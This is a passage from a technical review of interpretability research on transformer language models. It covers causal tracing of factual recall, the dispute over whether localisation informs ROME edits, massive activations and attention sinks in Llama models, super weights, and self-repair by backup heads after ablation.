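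However, the attention test can miss attention's contribution, because step 2 restores the stream only at the last subject token and leaves the earlier tokens of the name noisy. Attention at the last subject token copies that noise whether or not the experimenter freezes it. Restoring attention's clean output instead brings in clean information from the earlier tokens. This probably explains why, in GPT-J, restoring the earliest attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect but freezing attention did not. Meng and colleagues suggest that this early attention gathers the pieces of the name, much as it does for split words in Llama 2-7B. The test supports their view that the model doesn't recall the fact through attention at this token, but it can't show that recall would work without that attention.

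### What a restored state can and can't show

The residual stream is a running sum, so restoring the state at layer 15 also restores the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The 8.7 points therefore can't be attributed to layer 15 alone. Restoring the state after the first layer can also have a large effect even if that layer contributes little, because the state contains the clean embedding, which every later layer can use to recompute its output.

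Causal tracing is also a form of denoising, so unlike an ablation it doesn't show whether a component is necessary. Removing one MLP could do damage even though restoring it alone has a negligible effect. Restoring ten has a strong effect, but some of them may be unnecessary because they may carry the same information as others.

The severing test also creates an unnatural combination by pairing a clean early state with MLP outputs that the model computed from a noisy name. Those outputs may point to the wrong subject, so part of the lost effect could come from interference instead of missing facts. Freezing the MLPs at their average outputs would help separate these two causes.

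In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that measuring probabilities rather than logits exaggerated the importance of some tokens. In the multilingual model EuroLLM, probabilities made attention at the last subject token look more important than the MLPs at the last token of the prompt, so Fierro and colleagues based their main conclusions on logits.

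Finally, recall at the subject can't account for the early-layer damage in Chinchilla 7B, where the ablations left the subject's tokens intact.

### How early MLPs enrich the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked what the MLPs add at the subject's tokens. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J should complete with "Apple". First they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt cut it by 35–45%, and the layers that mattered most came earlier. The relation ("is owned by") apparently reaches the last token first, followed by information about the subject.

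To see what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. After removing common words, they calculated the attributes rate, which is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The rate rose to nearly 50% at the last subject token in the upper layers. For the average of the subject's raw token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the attributes must come from the layers.

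The researchers then zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token, did the same with attention, and measured the attributes rate at a later layer. They identified the early MLPs as the main source of the attributes and called the process subject enrichment. This ablation supports the account from causal tracing, although the researchers measured its effect on the content of the subject's state rather than on the model's answer.

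A high attributes rate also doesn't mean the state contains correct facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure counts only words that tend to appear in text about the subject and that the unembedding matrix can reveal.

Geva and colleagues attribute more of factual recall to lower MLPs and to attention than Meng and colleagues do. They found that in about 70% of predictions, an attention layer extracts the answer from the subject's state, often through heads whose own weights link subjects to attributes. An early MLP may therefore help a later head recall a fact that the MLP doesn't store.

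### The dispute over localisation and editing

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by editing facts. They treated the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's inner activation at the last subject token. Their method, ROME, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a chosen new answer, and then changes the matrix to

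$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys found in ordinary text and limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. For example, one such edit in layer 18 made GPT-2 XL respond as if the Space Needle were in Paris. The researchers took the success of these edits as evidence that middle MLPs store facts.

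Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this evidence is valid only if edits succeed more often where tracing locates the fact. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, comparing the tracing effect of the MLPs around a given layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at the layers researchers normally use worked even for the many facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

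ROME's high success rate leaves little variation to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets, so the high success rate can't fully explain why tracing predicts success so poorly. They also designed a task closer to causal tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. On this task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

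The mismatch probably arises because an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model normally recalls it. A strong vector added at the subject stays in the residual stream until attention copies it, so the edit can work equally well at several layers. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence for where a fact is stored. The severing test doesn't depend on editing, because it measures how the unedited model uses an early state. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how models store facts.

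On average, tracing does give some guidance about where to edit. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that editing late MLPs or attention layers worked considerably worse than editing the MLPs identified by tracing. Tracing can apparently locate a broadly suitable region but not the best layer for a particular fact.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned the tracing pattern. They applied causal tracing to grammatical agreement, such as the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and could no longer distinguish an early MLP site from a late attention site. This result alone may be weak evidence about recall, because a model doesn't need to look up facts about authors to choose "are" after "the authors". But many of the traces for facts also lacked a clear separation between the two sites, which is a more serious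 objection.

Niu and colleagues also doubt that the MLPs store knowledge. After a ROME edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They argue that MLPs store patterns for producing certain tokens after others. If they are right, early layers could still act through later MLPs, but "recalling a fact" would overstate what those MLPs do. Unlike Hase and colleagues, they expect a better understanding of mechanisms to improve editing if researchers look beyond the MLPs.

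### Replications in later models

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar early site in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used about 500 facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, and added noise separately to the subject and the date. When the subject was noisy, restoring the MLP output at layer 4 of the last subject token had the largest effect of any MLP, raising the probability of the answer by 0.549. Layers 4 to 8 formed the main site. When the date was noisy, restoring these MLP outputs had almost no effect. The early MLPs seem to process the subject in much the same way whatever the date, with later layers selecting the answer for the right time.

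The roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models using 100 facts that each model could complete. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effects. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention had larger effects than restoring the MLPs. But freezing that attention barely reduced the effect of a restored state.

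Choe and colleagues conclude that the severing test fails to suppress attention properly, though the blind spot described above offers another explanation, since attention can't collect clean information from earlier subject tokens that are still noisy. They therefore also set the outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token to zero and measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. Again, attention contributed more than MLPs in the Qwen-based models. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also ablated components, but attributed more of the factual prediction to MLPs.

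The early MLP site also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports it in all four models tested, two of them diffusion models, and an MLP knockout confirmed the location. Early attention also contributed in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model initialised from Qwen, but the MLPs remained the main site even in Qwen, which conflicts with Choe and colleagues' ranking.

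Attention and MLPs may both be necessary because they do different things. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that restoring only the early MLPs gave a recovery score of 0.917, compared with 0.207 for the late ones. Restoring attention in the first layer together with the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 gave 0.943, which was higher than either part alone and about the same as restoring everything in the early layers (0.936). This is consistent with attention first gathering the name and the MLPs then adding information about it.

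Fierro and colleagues found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and in mT5, which has a separate encoder, but not in the multilingual model XGLM, even for English prompts. In all three models, late MLPs at the end of the prompt also mattered, whereas Meng and colleagues had found that mainly attention mattered there.

Whether a model uses its early layers to recall a fact can depend on the form of the input as well as on the model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared language models with vision-language models built on them. When the subject was a name in the text, the language models used early layers at the name's tokens. When it was an image, three LLaVA models used only later layers at the end of the prompt, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both. The paper suggests this is because the LLaVA models can't use their early MLPs to recall facts about a subject they receive as an image.

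## The first token's massive activation in Llama 3 8B

In factual recall and word building, early layers matter because later layers use what they encode about the text. But an early MLP can be indispensable even if it encodes almost nothing about the text. In many models, including Llama 3 8B, an early MLP adds a huge vector to the residual stream at the first token that is practically the same on every prompt. This vector has no direct effect on predictions at later positions. But later heads attend to the first token when they have little to contribute, and without the vector they attend elsewhere.

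### A vector that hardly varies

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the stream whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 values met this definition. They were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the value in one coordinate averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the value in the other averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83). Both appeared abruptly in the output of the second layer and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

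Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama 2 7B produces these values. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same linear map to it on every prompt. This turns its normalised stream $\tilde h$ towards a particular direction $s$. For a few coordinates $k$, the output of one early MLP is then roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

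where $\lambda_k$ is very large. Tokens that line up with $s$ get an enormous output in all of these coordinates at once, and other tokens get almost none.

A massive activation depends far more on a token's position than on which token it is. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary at the start of a text, 127,956 out of 128,256 developed one. The first token receives nothing from later tokens, so if every prompt begins with the same start marker, the marker's vector is always the same and carries no information about the text that follows.

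### Parking attention at the first token

Normalisation before each later layer turns the huge vector into a moderate one that is almost fixed. Take the two averages for Llama 2 7B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates. If we ignore the other coordinates, the root-mean-square size is

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ turns the two values into about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. The key that a later head computes from this vector depends almost entirely on the two large coordinates, so it is nearly the same on every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in some heads the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match the keys of other ordinary tokens. This is key composition, as in induction, except that the early output marks a default position to attend to instead of a relevant one.

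An attention sink is a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. Heads may need a sink because their attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, attending to that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention and all the others 0.1 between them, and the first token's value is zero. If the first token dropped out of the softmax, the weight on every other token would become

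$$\frac{A_{ij}}{1-0.9} = 10\,A_{ij}$$

The head would add a vector pointing in the same direction but ten times as long. If this happened in most heads of most layers, the combined effect could easily ruin a prediction, even though the model had lost no information about the text. These numbers are invented, and an ablated first token would still receive some attention.

It is less clear whether the first token's value vectors are small enough to ignore. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe their norm as near zero, so a head attending to that token adds almost nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector at every position, and much the same one on different texts. They interpret it as a constant term in the attention output. The vector could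 be both small and constant, and later layers may still rely on it.

### Removing one MLP output at one token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the role of this vector in Llama 3 8B with a very narrow ablation. They removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token only:

$$x_{\text{first}} \leftarrow x_{\text{first}} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{first}})$$

The same MLP still ran at every other token, and all later layers recomputed. The table compares the intact model with the ablated one.

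| Measure in later layers | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| sink rate | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| length of the first token's vector compared with other tokens | about 100 times | at most 2 times |
| entropy of the token vectors | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |

The sink rate is the share of heads in a layer that give the first token an average of at least 0.3 of their attention. (For the length in the intact model, the caption of the corresponding plot gives about 1,000 times instead of 100.)

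The entropy measures how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions. Stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and let $p_j$ be $\sigma_j^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The entropy is then $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is close to zero when one direction accounts for almost everything. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation forces it down. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the total squared length of the others, then

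$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

If the first token has length 100 and the 100 other tokens each have length 1, $p_1$ is at least $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or 99%. The fall in entropy therefore largely follows from the first token's length, and by itself it doesn't show that the model compresses what it encodes about the other tokens. The disappearance of the sinks is more informative, because no such theorem guarantees it.

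Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report how the ablation changes these three internal measures, but they don't report the ablated model's perplexity or accuracy. Their experiment shows that an early MLP controls where later heads attend in Llama 3 8B, but not how much the model's predictions depend on those heads attending there.

The ablation also removed the MLP's whole output at that token, including its ordinary coordinates. A second experiment in Pythia 410M limited the largest value in the vector to smaller and smaller ranges. The entropy rose as expected, and the sinks generally weakened, though less predictably.

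Unlike Llama 3 8B, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in several stages, and removing any one stage only partly restored the entropy. To restore it, the researchers had to ablate the MLPs in layers 0, 5, 6 and 7 of Pythia and layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2, counting from zero. They also mention models in which sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

### Setting the activations to zero or to their mean

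Sun, Chen and colleagues measured how massive activations affect predictions in two Llama 2 models. They changed only the massive activations, in the layer where the activations first appear, and let the rest of the network recompute. They set the values either to zero or to their average over 100 texts. The table shows perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense benchmarks.

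| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero destroyed the 7B model's performance, while replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The later layers need the massive activations, but the small variation in their values between texts doesn't matter.

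Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found a milder effect in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Zeroing the six largest activations reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random activations reduced it only to 40.6%.

Zero ablation can therefore do enormous damage even when a layer computes almost nothing about the prompt. Losing a constant vector may explain some of the collapse that Lad and colleagues saw after deleting the first layer. But it can't explain the damage in GPT-2 small's name task, where mean ablation of the first MLP left any such vector in place, or in Chinchilla 7B, where the ablations left the first token untouched.

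A mean ablation preserves the massive activation only if the experimenter averages each position separately. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens, and some coordinate is 2,557 at the first token and near zero at the rest. The average over all positions is about 0.6. Replacing the first token's value with that average would remove the massive activation almost as completely as setting it to zero, and the result would look like evidence of lost information.

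### Super weights

In some models, removing a single weight can do similar damage. Each entry in an MLP's last matrix connects one inner unit to one coordinate of the stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries in this matrix for the coordinates with massive activations. Yu and colleagues had already traced the activation spikes to such entries in a 2024 paper, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, and named them super weights.

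In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In Mistral 7B, zeroing one weight raised perplexity from 8.08 to infinity and cut accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing three weights raised perplexity from 7.44 to infinity and cut accuracy from 80.8% to 25.1%, about what guessing would give. OLMo-7B lost less accuracy, dropping from 73.3% to 60.5%, but its perplexity still rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

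A weight's size alone doesn't make it critical. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights, with no measurable effect. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger top weights than OLMo-1B, where removing two super weights was catastrophic. They conclude that the phenomenon doesn't extend to all language models. But they chose these weights by size instead of by the activation spikes the weights cause, so they may have removed the wrong ones.

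This result shows how much predictions suffer in Llama 3 8B, which the MLP ablation didn't measure, but it comes from a different intervention. Subramanian and colleagues didn't check whether the sinks disappeared, or whether the three weights belong to the MLP that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated. Zeroing a weight also affects every token, though the effect should be largest where the activation is massive. We can reasonably infer that losing the massive activation ruins the predictions, but it is less certain that this happens because the sinks disappear.

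### Whether massive activations cause sinks

Two studies from 2026 give different answers. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations cause sinks. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears abruptly in the MLP of layer 7. After that layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction on every input, which gives later heads a stable key to attend to.

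Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that attention sinks don't depend on massive activations, and that the two usually occur together because of how current models normalise the residual stream. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing the normalisation each time.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
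| standard, on each component's input | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| extra normalisation of each output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| extra normalisation of each output, attention inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| squashing each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalising the outputs stops any one component from adding a huge vector. Squashing each coordinate separately stops a large coordinate from shrinking all the others. The largest activation fell sharply in all three variants, but the sinks remained, and perplexity was no worse than with standard normalisation. In the model that squashed each coordinate, heads still attended to the first token by default, but through some other mechanism.

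The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the groups studied different kinds of dependence. In a finished model such as Llama 3 8B, later heads have learned to identify the first token by its massive activation, so removing that activation removes the attention sinks. During training, a model that can't form massive activations learns another way to mark the first token. Massive activations therefore cause sinks in some trained models, but a model can develop sinks without them.

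Shi and colleagues' own results are compatible with this second view. Their attention map for layer 7 shows a sink, even though attention in that layer runs before the MLP that produces the massive activation. They attribute the sink to a stable direction the first token already has by then, which suggests that a consistent direction may matter more than extreme size.

Evidence also suggests that trained models can do without attention sinks and massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, which let it attend to something other than a real token. Massive activations never formed, and the model performed as well as the standard one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that letting each head scale its output according to the current input eliminated sinks and massive activations, with little effect on perplexity. These results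 fit the idea that heads need some way to contribute little, and that in a standard transformer they use the first token for this.

Massive activations may have other uses too. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image networks without attention, including ResNet18. They propose that massive activations keep a network's internal state away from points where a small change would alter which units are active, which makes the state harder to disrupt with small changes to the input. If this applies to language models too, zeroing a massive activation may do some of its damage through later MLPs at the same position.

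### Separating the effects of keys and values

Measuring how much of the damage comes from changes to attention sinks requires changing the first token's keys but not its values. Shi and colleagues come closest with a method that masks part of the first token's input to attention in every layer from where the massive activation emerges onward. At the highest setting, it masks the whole input, which removes both the key and the value. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking the whole input cut the MMLU score from 53.8% to 27.7%, close to guessing. But in a version fine-tuned on maths, the GSM8K score barely moved, from 20.3% to 20.9%.

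The masking probably doesn't remove the sink either. A zero key gives the first token an attention score of exactly zero, and in Llama 2 7B the scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative. If the same is true in Qwen3-4B, the first token could still attract much of the attention, but its value would be zero. This might explain why the model recovered so well when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it with the mask in place. Its average over five benchmarks was 62.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.9% when they added the full mask only after fine-tuning.

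Llama 3 8B allows a cleaner test because the first token's stream can affect later tokens only through its keys and values. The first step is to run the start marker through the model twice, once normally and once without the first layer's MLP output, and save its keys and values in all later layers. The second is to run many texts with the following combinations and measure the loss on the tokens after the marker.

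| First token's keys | First token's values | What the rise in loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | nothing (the baseline) |
| from the ablated run | original | the effect of changed attention |
| original | zero | the effect of losing the constant vector |
| from the ablated run | from the ablated run | the whole effect of the ablation at the first token |

The second row is path patching into the later heads' keys. In that run, heads that attend less to the first token also receive less of its constant vector. The third row shows how much this loss matters by itself. If the second run does great damage and the third does little, the harm comes from attention that has moved to other tokens. The third run uses zeros instead of values from the ablated run because, with those values, the heads would still give most of their attention to the first token but would copy an ordinary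 token's value from it, which could do damage of its own.

One can find the share for the whole MLP by removing its output at every token, then repeating this with the first token's original keys restored in all later layers. The fraction of the rise in loss that disappears is the share that depends on those keys. If most of the rise disappears, the damage from zero ablation is little evidence of what the first MLP computes from the text. If the loss stays high, the model must need what the MLP adds at the other tokens.

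## Backup heads, counterweights and erasure

In the cases so far, removing an early component did more damage than its direct effect because later components had relied on its output. Later components can also react in the opposite way. Some add more to the correct token's logit once an earlier component is gone, and others stop subtracting from it. Either reaction makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by this difference:

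$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The early component in the first worked example has a direct effect of 0.1 and a total effect of 2.9, so its self-repair is −2.8. Rushing and Nanda call negative self-repair of a helpful component "downstream breakage".

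Redundancy helps explain why direct and total effects correlate so poorly across a whole network, and why the damage from removing early layers stands out. It can't explain that damage itself, because redundancy makes removing a layer less harmful.

### Compensation in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that an ablation can leave the output unchanged for two different reasons. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a logit, and one later component reacts to it.

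| Later component | Logit before ablation | Logit after ablation | Early component's direct effect | Early component's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erases the signal | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| replaces the signal if it is missing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ablating the early component suggests that it does nothing in either case, while direct logit attribution assigns it a contribution of 2 in both. That figure is accurate if the later component is a backup, because the early component supplies the 2 in the intact model, but misleading if the later component is an eraser, because none of the 2 reaches the output.

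To measure compensation in Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

$$C = \sum_{l}\left(d_l^{\,\text{ablated}} - d_l^{\,\text{intact}}\right)$$

Here $d_l$ is the direct effect of later layer $l$. If the ablated layer's direct effect was $d$ and the normalisation scale stays fixed, the total effect is $d - C$. Compensation is complete when $C = d$.

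They calculated $d$ and $C$ for every layer on each of the 1,209 factual prompts and fitted a line for each layer. Among the attention layers, the relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where $d$ explained 92% of the variance in $C$. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.3. The slope of the line was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth, so compensation was usually incomplete.

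In the toy model, the sum $C$ mixes the two reactions. McGrath and colleagues found that, in single prompts, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit but did so less after the ablation.

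Attention accounts for much more of the response to early ablations than at layer 23, where almost all of the response comes from MLPs. At its peak, then, compensation in Chinchilla is mostly the result of MLPs no longer subtracting from the output, with little sign of one attention layer taking over from another.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads in GPT-2 small resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout can't be the only cause.

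### Whether early layers are less protected

In the early layers of Chinchilla 7B, $C$ and $d$ were only weakly related, but this doesn't show that later layers fail to compensate for the loss of an early one. An early layer's $d$ is close to zero on almost every prompt, so it has little variation with which to predict $C$. And because the total effect is $d - C$, a large total effect with $d$ near zero means that $C$ is large and negative. The later layers' contributions to the answer have fallen sharply, which hides any compensation among them.

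Ablating single heads gives better evidence. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 7B, on text like that used in training. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Heads in many later layers showed self-repair, but the early layers showed breakage. Even on the tokens where an early head contributes most directly, removing it tends to do more damage than losing that contribution alone would.

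This suggests that early layers are less protected, plausibly because a backup head relies on the same input as the head it replaces. When one late head is removed, the other can still use that input, but an early layer may supply it to both. In the name task, for example, a backup head presumably needs information about which name is repeated, just as a name mover does. If so, losing that information would disable both heads.

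But nobody has shown this directly. For a late head, the direct effect measures what the model would lose if later layers didn't react, so subtracting the actual loss gives the amount of repair. Early layers have no such baseline. If removing one would cause a loss of 5 points without compensation but actually causes a loss of 3, the measured self-repair is still −3, which misses the 2 restored points. McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether later layers replace missing features, the kind of repair that would matter most here, as well as missing logits.

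Weaker protection would explain only why the damage stays visible. The damage itself must come from how later components use the early output, or from the replacement the experimenter substituted for it.

### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups belong to the name-prediction circuit, in which three name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads that can do the same. On its prompts, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured a logit difference in favor of the correct name of 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 with all three name movers removed. Their removal raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

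To test whether this rise helped preserve the answer, the experimenters removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The model then lost a further 0.57 logits. Removing the name movers therefore loses 0.28 logits when the backups can change their outputs, and about 0.85 when they can't.

Removing the name movers, the heads that copy the answer, caused a drop of 0.28 logits, while reversing the position signal from early heads in the same circuit caused a drop of about four. The interventions and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a ranking by total effect would still put the early heads far above the name movers. Part of that difference comes from the backup heads, which compensate when the name movers are removed and so make them look unimportant.

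A backup is also hard to find, since ablating it does little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore ablates each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads $S$, and scores how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, with } S \text{ already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, with } S \text{ present})$$

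The size of an effect, $\mathcal{E}$, is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Raising every logit equally doesn't change $\mathcal{E}$, and the experimenter can compute it without knowing the right answer.

The table shows how well different scores separate the eight known backup heads from the other candidates. An AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup candidate, so 0.5 is chance level.

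| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| best other score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| growth between the two | 0.941 |
| growth, with normalisation scales frozen | 0.983 |

Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model identifies backup heads barely better than guessing. Ablating them after removing the name movers is also a mediocre guide, because the effect is large for heads that always mattered. Only the increase in effect between the two conditions isolates the heads whose importance depends on what is missing. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically and not to any disturbance.

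The AUC overstates how good the ranking is, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557, where 1 is perfect and a random order would give about 0.06. Some of the highest-ranked heads are therefore not documented backups, although they may still take part in the repair. When the experimenters froze the top eight heads, the model lost 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups.

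The same score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.123. The tests included removing duplicate-token and induction heads. Some of those heads are very early, which is a hint that early heads have backups too.

### What backup heads respond to in Pythia

When the name movers are removed, a backup head might respond directly to the absence of their output from its input, or the loss might first change other components, which then change the backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities in Pythia models on the name task.

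They began by splitting the damage exactly. If $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference, then

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$R$ is the contribution regained when copy-suppression heads, like head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, suppress the answer less. $B$ is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. $D$ is the direct effect and $H$ is the total effect, so $R + B + N$ is self-repair. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads that retrieve the correct name caused 0.97 logits of self-repair. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from other components, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

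Gupta and colleagues then compared two interventions:

- In a full ablation, they set the outputs of the retrieval heads to zero, and every later component recomputed.
- In a path cut, they removed those outputs only from the inputs of selected later heads. Every other component still received them.

The copy-suppression heads' contribution to the answer rose after the path cut, so they respond directly to the retrieved name. In Pythia-410M, fully ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removed almost all of this suppression. The backup heads' average contribution rose after a full ablation, but barely changed or fell slightly after a path cut.

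Gupta and colleagues had chosen the backups for their response to full ablation, though on separate prompts, so the rise was expected. The lack of a rise after the path cut is more informative, because it means that the ablation affects the backups largely through other components, which the experiment doesn't identify. Self-repair, like the damage from removing an early layer, can therefore depend on intermediate components.

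Another experiment froze the responding heads at their original outputs. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits was removed.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss when all components can react | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
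| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

(In the 1.4B model, freezing also lowered the removed contribution itself, to 0.71.)

Ablating the retrieval heads made the answer slightly stronger in the three smaller models, so an experimenter looking only at total effects would conclude that these heads do harm. In the larger models most of the loss remained, partly because their suppression heads had been subtracting less from the answer, which left less to recover. The two strongest suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the answer in the intact 410M model, but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

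With both kinds of response frozen, the 2.8B model lost twice what the removed heads had contributed directly. Retrieval heads also seem to help the answer indirectly, and repair normally hides the loss of that help. Some of the extra damage may instead come from combining frozen outputs with a residual stream that no longer matches them. Either way, a component can have a small total effect even when later components depend on it.

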